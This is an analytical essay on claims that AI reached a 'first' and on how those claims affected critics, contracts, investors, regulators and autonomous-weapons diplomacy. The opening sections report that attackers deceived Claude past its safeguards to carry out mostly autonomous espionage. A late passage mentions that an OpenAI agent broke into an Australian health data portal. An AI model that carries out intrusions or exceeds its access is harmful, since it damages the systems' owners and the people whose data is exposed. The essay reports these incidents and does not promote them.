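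Critics mainly wanted more evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces defenders use to look for the same intruder. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, made the same point in the university's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with firms and laboratories that have agreements with it. That helps those defenders but leaves everyone else unable to check the claim. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know how often humans had to step in.

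Some critics doubted that the feat was possible. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, asked in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) why attackers could get so much out of a model that frustrated everyone else. His question was fair in 2025 but is much weaker now that agents routinely finish long technical tasks. Others questioned Anthropic's motives. After a US senator expressed alarm, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him that he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", as The Stack reports. Anthropic did stand to gain, because the story made Claude look powerful and supported the company's warnings about AI. But it was also admitting that spies had got past its safeguards by deception, and a company would not choose to invent that.

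Most of the experts in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* thought it made little difference to the danger whether Claude had done 50% or 90% of the work. They were right about the danger, but the claim of a first depends on Claude's share, because an attack in which people did half the work had "substantial human intervention".

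Nobody has refuted the claim. MITRE, a non-profit that keeps a widely used catalogue of hacking methods, has added the campaign to it. The entry closely follows Anthropic's account, so it shows that specialists took the report seriously but does not independently confirm it. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the original wording. It also reported that criminals, activists and other governments' spies had since adopted the same methods, and it listed indicators of compromise for at least one of the new cases. Mostly autonomous attacks are therefore much more plausible than they were in November 2025, but the claim that this campaign was the first still rests on Anthropic's word.

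### Which claims last

| | Evidence in the announcement | Who could contradict it | Time to correction | What is left of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 2023 | A colonel's spoken account | The Air Force | About a day after the headlines | A thought experiment |
| PromptLock, 2025 | The files' fingerprints | The program's authors | Eight days | The first known program of its kind, but a prototype |
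| Espionage campaign, 2025 | A description and an estimate, with the technical traces kept private | The attackers | One day for the request rate; no change to the estimate | The whole claim, still unconfirmed |

Three famous cases are too few to give a rate, and they are famous partly because people disputed them. They suggest that the true part of a claim lasts when outsiders can inspect the evidence. Anyone could look up ESET's files, so the program's existence was never in doubt, and the NYU team could recognise its own work. Hamilton's story had no such evidence, and no part of it stood after he withdrew it.

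A claim can also survive because nobody who knows better will speak. The Air Force and the NYU team both had good reason to come forward. Chinese spies do not, so the survival of Anthropic's claim is weaker evidence for it than it seems. By contrast, the mistaken claim about ten Erdős problems collapsed within days because the man who kept the list of open problems saw it. How much a claim's survival counts in its favour depends on who could have corrected it and whether they had reason to.

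Where a caveat appears also matters. ESET stated clearly that nobody had used PromptLock in an attack, but it said this in the body of the text, while the headline said "ransomware". If the company had announced "a prototype of AI-powered ransomware", a headline writer would have had to remove the word "prototype" deliberately. The trial of health press releases gives some support for this, because news headlines tended to follow the headlines of the releases, and releases with careful headlines got just as much coverage.

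## What claims of a first do to contracts and investment

Investors and business partners often act on a claim of a first before anyone can check it. A claim to have reached AGI would even have had legal force under a contract that Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2019. Some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology would end once OpenAI reached AGI, so OpenAI's board could have shifted billions of dollars by deciding that it had. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. About four months later, OpenAI's Greg Brockman closed a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

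### A licence that ended at AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In OpenAI's (2019) announcement, Brockman said the company needed money for computing and would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. "Pre-AGI" limited the licence, because OpenAI could cut off Microsoft's access if OpenAI's board determined that the company had built AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, the aim was to keep a potentially world-changing technology from ending up with a single profit-driven company.

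Brockman's announcement described AGI as a system that masters more fields than any one human, each to the level of a world expert. The contract set a lower bar, defining AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. The contract became public in May 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. OpenAI's charter has almost the same wording but says "systems", so a collection of specialised models would probably not have counted under the contract.

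The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about agreeing to the AGI clause in 2019, when people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that some of them thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" and accepted it because Microsoft was far behind in AI. Both accounts may be right, since an executive who thought AGI was a fantasy had little reason to fight over a badly written clause about it.

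When Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, the companies added "sufficient AGI" as a second trigger for ending Microsoft's exclusive rights. It would apply if OpenAI's board determined that the company's AI could generate the maximum profits the early investors could claim. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* puts the total at about $100 billion, at a time when OpenAI was losing money and expected no annual profit until 2029. That article says the systems had to generate the returns, but the investor documents required only "the ability to generate" them, according to The Information's report, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. A forecast could therefore have been enough, though Microsoft had to approve the method behind it.

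Microsoft's part of that sum was $92 billion, which Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) traces to planning documents from early 2023. Under terms that came out at the trial, reported by California Insider, this amount would rise with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. The 20% increases alone would have more than doubled it, to over $184 billion, within four years. If the trigger rose with the investors' entitlement, the contract terms alone would have required OpenAI's AI to be worth a fifth more each year to stay equally close to "sufficient AGI".

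### Who gained from an early declaration

OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because it could then sell its best technology without Microsoft's claims on it, while Microsoft stood to gain from a late declaration or none. Their leaders' opinions matched these interests, though each may have believed what he was saying. In 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman was suggesting that AGI was within sight. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of claiming an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and proposed a far stricter test, which was for the world economy to grow by 10% a year.

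According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI executives discussed declaring AGI when they released a coding agent better than an advanced human programmer. Programming is one occupation, so such an agent would hardly have outperformed people at "most economically valuable work". But OpenAI's own board had the power to decide, and Microsoft would have had to go to court to undo the decision. The agent's actual abilities might still have affected the outcome, but only after a long lawsuit over what "most" means.

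Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its approval to become a more conventional for-profit company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that OpenAI would have lost up to $10 billion in funding if it had not made the change by the end of 2025. Microsoft withheld its approval and asked for the clause to be removed. Negotiators also considered replacing AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have made the trigger harder to reach but no clearer.

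### The expert panel

The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October kept the trigger but required an "independent expert panel" to verify any declaration of AGI, so OpenAI's board no longer had the final say. Microsoft got about 27% of the restructured company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion, and rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI itself.

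Large sums still depended on the panel. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft 20% of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. At a hypothetical revenue of $50 billion a year, verification one year earlier would have saved OpenAI $10 billion. Microsoft would have recovered a little over a quarter of that on paper through its stake in OpenAI, so it still preferred a later date. Verification would also have ended Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers through its Azure cloud, as well as its access to confidential research methods, which would expire in 2030 at the latest. Only OpenAI could start the process, so it could have built AGI without disclosing it.

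The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* complained that the companies had published no clear definition, no criteria and no list of panel members, and that the two parties with the most at stake were in charge of the process. The criticism is fair as far as the public is concerned, but the companies did have a definition. Their joint statement on Microsoft's blog in February 2026 referred to "the contractual definition of AGI", though outsiders first saw the 2019 version three months later, when the clause was no longer in force. A panel with an unpublished standard might still have been fairer to Microsoft than OpenAI's board, but it could not have shown anyone else whether AGI had arrived.

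The companies' leaders spoke poorly of the term AGI, although they had staked a lot of money on it. Altman said in August 2025 that it was "not a super useful term". Windows Central reports that in another interview he proposed that people agree that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and added, "okay, fine, we built AGIs". In February 2026 he told Forbes that "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he took it back, calling it "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*. The panel clause was in force at the time, but nobody seems to have treated the remark to Forbes as starting the process. Altman was speaking to a journalist, and only a declaration by the company had force under the contract.

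### Why the trigger went

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon, and the joint statement said that "AGI definition and processes are unchanged." That remained true for only two months. Amazon had said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft suggested it might dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon's cloud business but did not take legal action.

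Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published on 27 April, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It keeps its licence until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell its products through any cloud provider. Field points out in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead* that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI.

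| Period | Who could decide that AGI had arrived | What the decision would have ended |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to October 2025 | OpenAI's board; from 2023 also for "sufficient AGI", by a method Microsoft approved | Microsoft's access to later technology, or its exclusive rights |
| October 2025 to April 2026 | OpenAI, subject to the expert panel | Revenue payments, Azure exclusivity and access to research methods |
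| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Neither company has explained in detail why it gave up the trigger. Microsoft said in its announcement that the new terms provide "greater predictability", which both sides had reason to want. Under the October terms, Microsoft could have lost its payments in any year, and OpenAI could have owed them indefinitely if the panel was never convinced. A fixed end date and a cap removed both risks. OpenAI also got access to other clouds, which it needed for the Amazon deal. It was reportedly preparing to sell shares, and a large debt that depended on an undefined event would have been awkward to explain to buyers. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, whose vague wording led to bitter lawsuits.

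At the September briefing, someone asked Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. Siegler quotes him as replying that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Five months earlier, when the clause still applied, he would have needed a lawyer's help to word that answer. The end of the clause may have made OpenAI bolder, but Astra was also much better than earlier models, which would explain the bolder language too.

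### Do investors pay for the word "AI"?

There is little direct evidence on what a claim of a first is worth to investors. Most studies examine something broader, such as whether a company is labeled "AI" or announces an investment in AI.

*The State of AI 2019*, a report by the London investment firm MMC Ventures, reviewed 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies. In about 40% of them, it found no evidence that AI mattered to what the company sold. Start-ups with the AI label nevertheless raised 15–50% more in funding rounds than other technology companies. Outside databases had applied many of the labels, so the founders had not necessarily lied, although they had little incentive to correct mistaken ones.

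The funding premium for AI start-ups is only a correlation. These companies may need more money for computers and specialists, or may attract founders who would raise more in any field. Investors may have good reason to favour companies that really use AI. Tania Babina and colleagues (2024) counted AI specialists in firms' workforces from résumés, so the measure did not depend on the firms' own claims. Between 2010 and 2018, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI staff was associated with about 20% higher sales and 22% higher market value. To measure the effect of the AI label alone, researchers would need to study companies that changed their label and nothing else.

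The nearest thing to that experiment took place before the AI boom. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-style names in 1998 and 1999. They used an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved without the news and treats the rest as the effect of the news. For each day *t*,

abnormal return = *R*ₜ − (*α* + *β* × market return on day *t*),

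where *R*ₜ is the share's actual return, and *α* and *β* describe how it usually moves with the market. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement and average them across companies, so that unrelated news about individual firms tends to cancel out. Over the ten days around the announcement, the average abnormal return was about 74%. It was much the same for companies that did almost no business on the internet.

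Many of these were small companies in the middle of a bubble, so their 74% gain is a poor guide to what an AI announcement would do today. But it is better evidence than a funding premium that the label itself affects investors, because the name changed while the business often did not. A later study by Cooper, Rau and others found that after the crash, share prices also rose at companies that dropped the same kind of name, so investors seem to have been rewarding whatever was in fashion.

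*Impact of artificial intelligence investment on firm value* (2022), by Ariel Lui, Maggie Lee and Eric Ngai, examined 62 listed companies that had announced investments in AI. Their shares fell by an average of 1.77% on the day of the announcement, and companies with weak computing skills or poor credit ratings did worse. The result suggests that investors before the AI boom did not automatically value a company more highly for announcing an investment in AI. However, the sample is small and predates ChatGPT, and announcing spending differs from announcing success.

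Individual cases can support opposite conclusions about how AI announcements affect share prices. In January 2023, shares in the media company BuzzFeed more than doubled in a day on news that it would use OpenAI's technology for quizzes, but within three months they were worth less than before the announcement. Two weeks after that jump, an advertisement for Google's chatbot Bard included its false claim that the James Webb telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside our solar system, which another telescope had done in 2004. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day, and headlines blamed the false claim. But Google had also given a disappointing presentation that morning, and Microsoft had shown off its own AI search engine the day before. One company's share price on one day isn't enough to separate the effects of these events.

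### Exscientia and Insilico

The two drug companies with the best-known firsts raised a lot of money soon after claiming them. Exscientia raised $60 million in May 2020, four months after its claim, and another $225 million in the spring of 2021 in a round led by SoftBank. It raised roughly $500 million more when it listed on the Nasdaq that October, including private share sales at the same time. Insilico announced its AI-chosen target and AI-generated molecule for lung fibrosis in February 2021 and raised $255 million four months later. It raised nearly $300 million more when it listed in Hong Kong at the end of 2025, after publishing its Phase 2a results.

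The claims may have attracted the money, but the order of events also fits other explanations. Investors were investing heavily in biotechnology in 2020 and 2021, whether or not a company had claimed a first. Exscientia's claim was worded to exclude Recursion, yet Recursion raised more than $430 million when it listed in April 2021. Insilico raised its second large sum after a randomised trial, which gave investors evidence beyond the claim of a first.

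Exscientia's investors invested before the public knew that the partners had dropped DSP-1181. When Recursion agreed to take over the company in 2024, the deal valued it at $688 million, less than investors had put in during 2020 and 2021. Many biotechnology shares fell as far in those years, so this is weak evidence that the claim of a first misled anyone. But it does show that investors cannot judge from a claim about who designed a molecule whether the molecule will work.

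### OpenAI's share sale

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a share sale. In a statement reprinted by Fortune (2026), the company explained that it was making the filing public because it expected the news to get out anyway, and added that it had not decided on timing. The same day, it published a plan to give everyone an AGI. TechRadar said that releasing the two together made the plan look more like public relations. Brockman's remark about the AGI era followed in September.

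Ten days after Brockman's briefing, The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not go public that year, which counts against the theory that it was talking up its shares. The remark may still have helped to attract private investors, customers or staff. OpenAI has no public share price on which to run an event study, and it makes announcements of some kind nearly every week, so one that falls close to a financing step proves very little.

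### When an overstated claim breaks the law

US regulators have punished some companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice lawyers call "AI washing". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first two cases in March 2024 against investment advisers, one of which had claimed a first. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, brought another case over the claim of "the world's first robot lawyer".

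| Company | Its claim | What the authorities found or alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | It could not substantiate the claim | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Delphia | Its AI used clients' data to invest | It had no such capability | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Presto Automation | Its drive-through AI removed the need for human order-takers | Most orders needed human help | SEC order without a fine, 2025 |
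| Nate | Its shopping app completed purchases by AI | Allegedly, workers abroad did it by hand | Civil and criminal charges against the founder, 2025 |
| DoNotPay | "The world's first robot lawyer" | It never tested whether the service matched a human lawyer | $193,000 settlement with the FTC, 2025 |

All five claims concerned something an investigator could check, such as who typed in an order or whether a test existed, and none of the cases depended on a definition of AI. Prosecutors did not have to argue about whether Nate's software was intelligent, because they alleged that its rate of automation was effectively zero.

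The legal test depends on who is speaking. An investment adviser may not advertise a material fact unless it has a reasonable basis for believing that it can substantiate it when the SEC asks. Putting the burden on the adviser suits claims of a first, because a regulator would struggle to prove that an earlier AI adviser existed. Other companies get more protection under the main US rule against securities fraud. The SEC must show that a statement connected with the buying or selling of securities was false or misleading, that a reasonable investor would have cared, and that the speaker knew it was wrong or was reckless. When a company is selling securities, carelessness can be enough under a separate provision, which the SEC used against Presto.

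Courts also tend to excuse vague boasting, on the theory that no reasonable investor relies on it. Unfortunately, this encourages companies to be vague. A founder can end up in court for saying "our app completes 93% of purchases without a human", but probably not for saying "we are in the AGI era", since nobody can prove it false. But in *Omnicare* (2015), a case about statements in share offerings, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can mislead if the speaker does not sincerely hold it, or leaves out facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear.

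The rules are strictest for a company selling shares to the public for the first time. Buyers can sue it over a material falsehood in the offering documents without proving that anyone intended to deceive them, and the protection US law gives to forecasts by listed companies does not cover a first sale. If OpenAI revives its plans to go public, its lawyers will have to decide whether the prospectus should mention an AGI era and, if so, how to define the term.

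## What claims of a first do to government attention and law

Governments, like investors, sometimes react to a claim of a first before anyone has checked it. Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible event that puts a problem on the political agenda. John Kingdon described such events in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on 247 interviews about how health and transport issues reached the top of the US government's agenda. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland tested the idea on earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or shows that worse harm is possible, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time.

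A claim can meet this definition even when the event it describes does not. Ukraine tested autonomous drones around 2024, but the test could not focus attention until the manufacturer described it in June 2026.

### Attention, agenda and decision

An event has government attention when officials talk about it, and a place on the agenda when they set aside time to deal with the problem, for example in a hearing or a round of negotiations. A decision changes a law, a budget or a state's official position. Governments can talk about a subject for years without deciding anything, though commentators often treat a burst of speeches as a sign that a decision is coming.

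Kingdon thought that focusing events rarely lead to a decision by themselves. Officials also need a workable proposal and favourable politics, which usually develop separately from the event. In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska, and in August 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act. Members of Congress had been arguing since the 1970s over bills on who should pay for spills, and the accident ended the deadlock. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 similarly helped supporters of existing proposals for federal spending on education, who got their law within a year.

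Since proposals usually exist before the event, a decision that follows a claim may owe little to it. Different evidence bears on each effect.

| Effect | Evidence that the claim caused it | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Officials name the event, and discuss the subject more than before | They discussed it just as much beforehand |
| A place on the agenda | They schedule a new hearing, meeting or mandate after the claim | They had already fixed the date |
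| A decision | A government changes its position afterwards and gives the claim as a reason | It had started drafting earlier, its position stayed the same, or another event explains the change |

### The UN talks and the Libya report

The UN's negotiations on autonomous weapons are a good test because they have run for more than a decade and states' positions are on record. They take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members put the subject on their agenda in 2013 and held expert meetings each year from 2014 to 2016.

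The talks had been going on for years and were already stuck when drones attacked retreating troops in Libya in 2020. At a session in March 2019, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty, complained that "a small group of states" had limited the ambition of the majority.

The UN panel's report on Libya made headlines around the world in the spring of 2021, and the convention's members held a review conference that December. These conferences take place only every five years and can launch treaty negotiations, so this one was a good opportunity for the claim to have an effect. But UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations, reported that the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Russia had used the consensus rule to block progress in the expert group just before the conference. The conference then told the group to "consider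 proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" and gave it ten days of meetings in 2022, according to the campaign, now called Stop Killer Robots.

The one change UNA-UK recorded was that New Zealand had recently added its support to that of 66 other countries. New Zealand may have had the Libya report in mind, but only a statement from its government could show that. The report drew a great deal of attention to the subject, but the states that had been blocking continued to do so.

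### Before and after the claims of 2026

The claims of 2026 also came shortly before a review conference, and this time there are better counts of states' positions. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks how many states wanted to start negotiations from a draft that the expert group's Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. There were 46 at the end of 2025. Another 26 joined them at the March 2026 session, and four more at the session from 31 August to 4 September, making 76. Of these, 70 belong to the convention, a majority of its members.

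The manufacturer's claim about Ukraine appeared in June, and The New York Times published its investigation of the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia on 24 August, so most of the movement came before either claim. On this count, the claims won over at most four new states. This doesn't prove that they had less effect than whatever happened in March, because by August there were fewer states left to persuade, and a joint statement by the African members had helped to raise the March figure. But if the claims had shocked governments into changing their minds, the September figure should have been higher.

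The claims did not put the subject on the agenda either. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* describes a 31-minute meeting in November 2025 at which the members had already fixed the dates of both expert sessions and of the review conference. On 25 August, a day after the Times investigation, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross jointly appealed for a treaty. They warned that "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The investigation may not have prompted the appeal, because the expert session was due to open six days later and the two had made the same call before. *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, shows that they first made it about two years before the briefing, with the end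 of 2026 as the deadline. "Close to crossing" also suggests that they did not think the Ukrainian test had crossed the line in 2024.

The text under negotiation was mostly finished before the claims appeared. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the August session, the chair circulated a new version on 5 June, days before the Ukrainian claim. On 7 July, the day after the drone exploded in Zaporizhzhia, he sent out a draft final report containing the June text. He opened the last session by telling delegates that, as at earlier sessions, there would be no general debate. He said their positions were "largely known or even well known" and that they had the room for only 30 more hours.

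### What states said in September

States made general statements the following week, at a meeting to prepare for the review conference. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026) transcribes them. None of the first 26 delegations to speak named the Ukrainian test or the deaths in Zaporizhzhia. Ireland came closest, mentioning "concerning reports of the use of these systems in contemporary conflicts", and New Zealand said that the use of such weapons was accelerating.

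This silence is surprising, since the investigation was only two weeks old and concerned a member state's weapon. The meeting's procedure may partly explain it. Before the speeches, Russia said it would accept the meeting's rules only if observers, such as campaign groups, did not accuse member states of anything. That condition did not bind governments, and Ireland raised reports of incendiary weapons in Ukraine. Still, diplomats who needed Russia's agreement in November had a reason to be tactful.

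Russia and the United States, the two states that mattered most, did not change their positions. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript of the session on autonomous weapons, Russia's delegate said, "Our position remains unchanged." He saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that existing law already covers these weapons, and said they have big advantages. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Earlier in the session, Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would not settle the outstanding issues.

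The expert group's final text became weaker after the claims. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that removed references to ethics, the design and development of weapons, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. A traceability requirement might have helped investigators find out who or what chose the target in a case like Zaporizhzhia. The group did agree for the first time on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which the American delegate said had "long eluded us".

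Outside the conference room, commentators used the claims to argue for opposing policies. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) cited both incidents three days before the review conference as reasons to negotiate a binding treaty. Gerald Mako, a researcher at Cambridge, used the same Ukrainian test in Small Wars Journal to argue that Washington should avoid a binding ban and press for international standards on testing and accountability. In line with Kingdon's account, both writers attached a new event to an existing proposal, and the event did not favour either proposal.

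### The November conference

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 and ran into the early hours of the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the fullest account and gives the successive wordings in detail, though Løvold plainly favours a treaty and part of what he reports from the closed sessions is hearsay.

A clear majority began the week in favour of negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening the objectors had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets, the diplomatic mark for disputed text. On Friday the majority offered a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain, and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an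 instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

The expert group will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to Jurist, a legal news service, the members will not decide whether it is binding until they finish drafting it. The United States had argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty, and Russia had repeated that existing humanitarian law was enough. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward", but the headline of Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, is more accurate.

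During the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the largest number of the year. The rise from 76 in September to 98 in November does not show a delayed effect of the claims, because the two figures measure different things. The 76 states had backed negotiations on a particular text, while Jurist describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument. Automated Decision Research had already counted 130 states that had at some time expressed general support for one.

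The new mandate replaces the "possible measures" of the December 2021 mandate with "an instrument". Most of that progress dates from 2023, when the members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". It is hard to find a state that changed its position because of claims of a first, and the governments taking part hardly mentioned them.

One reason may be that the same claim motivates both supporters and opponents of a treaty. If a cheap drone can find and kill people without a pilot, supporters have more reason to hurry, but an army that wants such drones has more reason to refuse. A convincing claim that a weapon works may therefore harden opposition among states with the power to block a treaty.

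### AlphaGo and China's plan

AlphaGo's victories are the most often cited example of a first that changed a government's policy. In March 2016, DeepMind's program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at the board game Go. In May 2017, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, three games to none. That July, China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan.

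In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie China's "Sputnik moment" and pointed out that the government released its national AI plan less than two months after Ke's defeat. Paul Mozur's New York Times article *Beijing Wants A.I. to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017) gives this view some support, reporting that two professors who had advised the government on AI thought Lee Sedol's defeat had deeply impressed Chinese politicians.

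The dates show that officials were at work on AI before either match.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy lists AI among its priorities |
| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| 16 March 2016 | China's legislature approves a five-year plan that mentions AI technology |
| May 2016 | Four government bodies issue a three-year plan for the AI industry |
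| October 2016 | The White House publishes two reports on AI, including a research strategy |
| March 2017 | The premier mentions AI in the government's annual report for the first time |
| 23–27 May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| 8 July 2017 | The State Council approves the national AI plan, which it publishes on 20 July |

The match against Ke Jie is very unlikely to have caused the plan. The State Council approved it only six weeks after his last game, which left very little time to write a national strategy and clear it with the ministries. China's authorities also stopped broadcasters and websites from showing the match live, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it roused the nation.

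The match against Lee Sedol is more likely to have influenced the 2017 plan, because it came 16 months earlier and the advisers mentioned it specifically. It can't explain the five-year plan, which the legislature approved the day after the last game. It may have hastened the three-year plan, and it probably helped turn an industrial programme into a strategy with the leadership's full backing. But the advisers were speaking in hindsight, and may have given a dramatic match too much credit and committee work too little. The American reports are another possible explanation, since Chinese planners followed them closely. AlphaGo's win probably had more effect on the 2017 plan's timing and status than on whether China adopted one.

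### DeepSeek

Eight years later, Americans made the same comparison about a Chinese company. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, saying that it performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and let anyone download it. The company had said that the final training run for an earlier model, on which R1 was based, cost less than $6 million. Many people took that for the total cost, although it left out earlier research and experiments. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered, and President Trump described the release as a "wake-up call" for American industry.

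R1 clearly drew government attention. It also led to some decisions, and the cause is clear because they name DeepSeek. Texas banned the company's app from government devices on 31 January, several federal bodies did the same, and members of Congress introduced a bill to ban it across the federal government.

The larger American policies of that winter came too early to be a response to R1. Trump announced the Stargate data centre project, with promised investment of up to $500 billion, on 21 January. On 23 January, before the markets and most politicians had noticed R1, he ordered officials to write a national AI plan. The plan appeared in July, on the schedule the order had set. It emphasised competition with China, as American policy had done since at least the chip export controls of October 2022.

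The effect on export controls is the hardest to judge. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. DeepSeek's success strengthened the case for this restriction, although officials in the previous administration had already considered it. Any effect from DeepSeek lasted about three months, because by July the government had said it would allow the sales again. In December Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a more powerful chip.

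Americans called DeepSeek's R1 a Sputnik moment mostly to argue for measures they already wanted. The government had responded differently to Sputnik itself. Within a year of the satellite's launch, Congress had created NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, and the National Science Foundation's budget rose from about $40 million to about $134 million. In the spring after R1's release, the White House proposed cutting the foundation's budget by more than half while protecting AI research, and Congress largely refused the cut.

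### Washington after the AGI statements

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's Greg Brockman suggested that the AGI era had begun, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang soon declared that AGI had arrived. In the first notable White House reaction, on 14 September, the president dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). If officials had believed the AGI claims, the government should have treated them as urgent instead.

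The tone changed over the next two months. On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

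Trump called the fears a hoax after the AGI statements, so other causes must account for at least part of the later change. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to the danger then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). In the same month the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its health data portals in June. The heads of several AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Polls showed that most Americans thought AI was moving too fast, and the midterm elections were due on 3 November.

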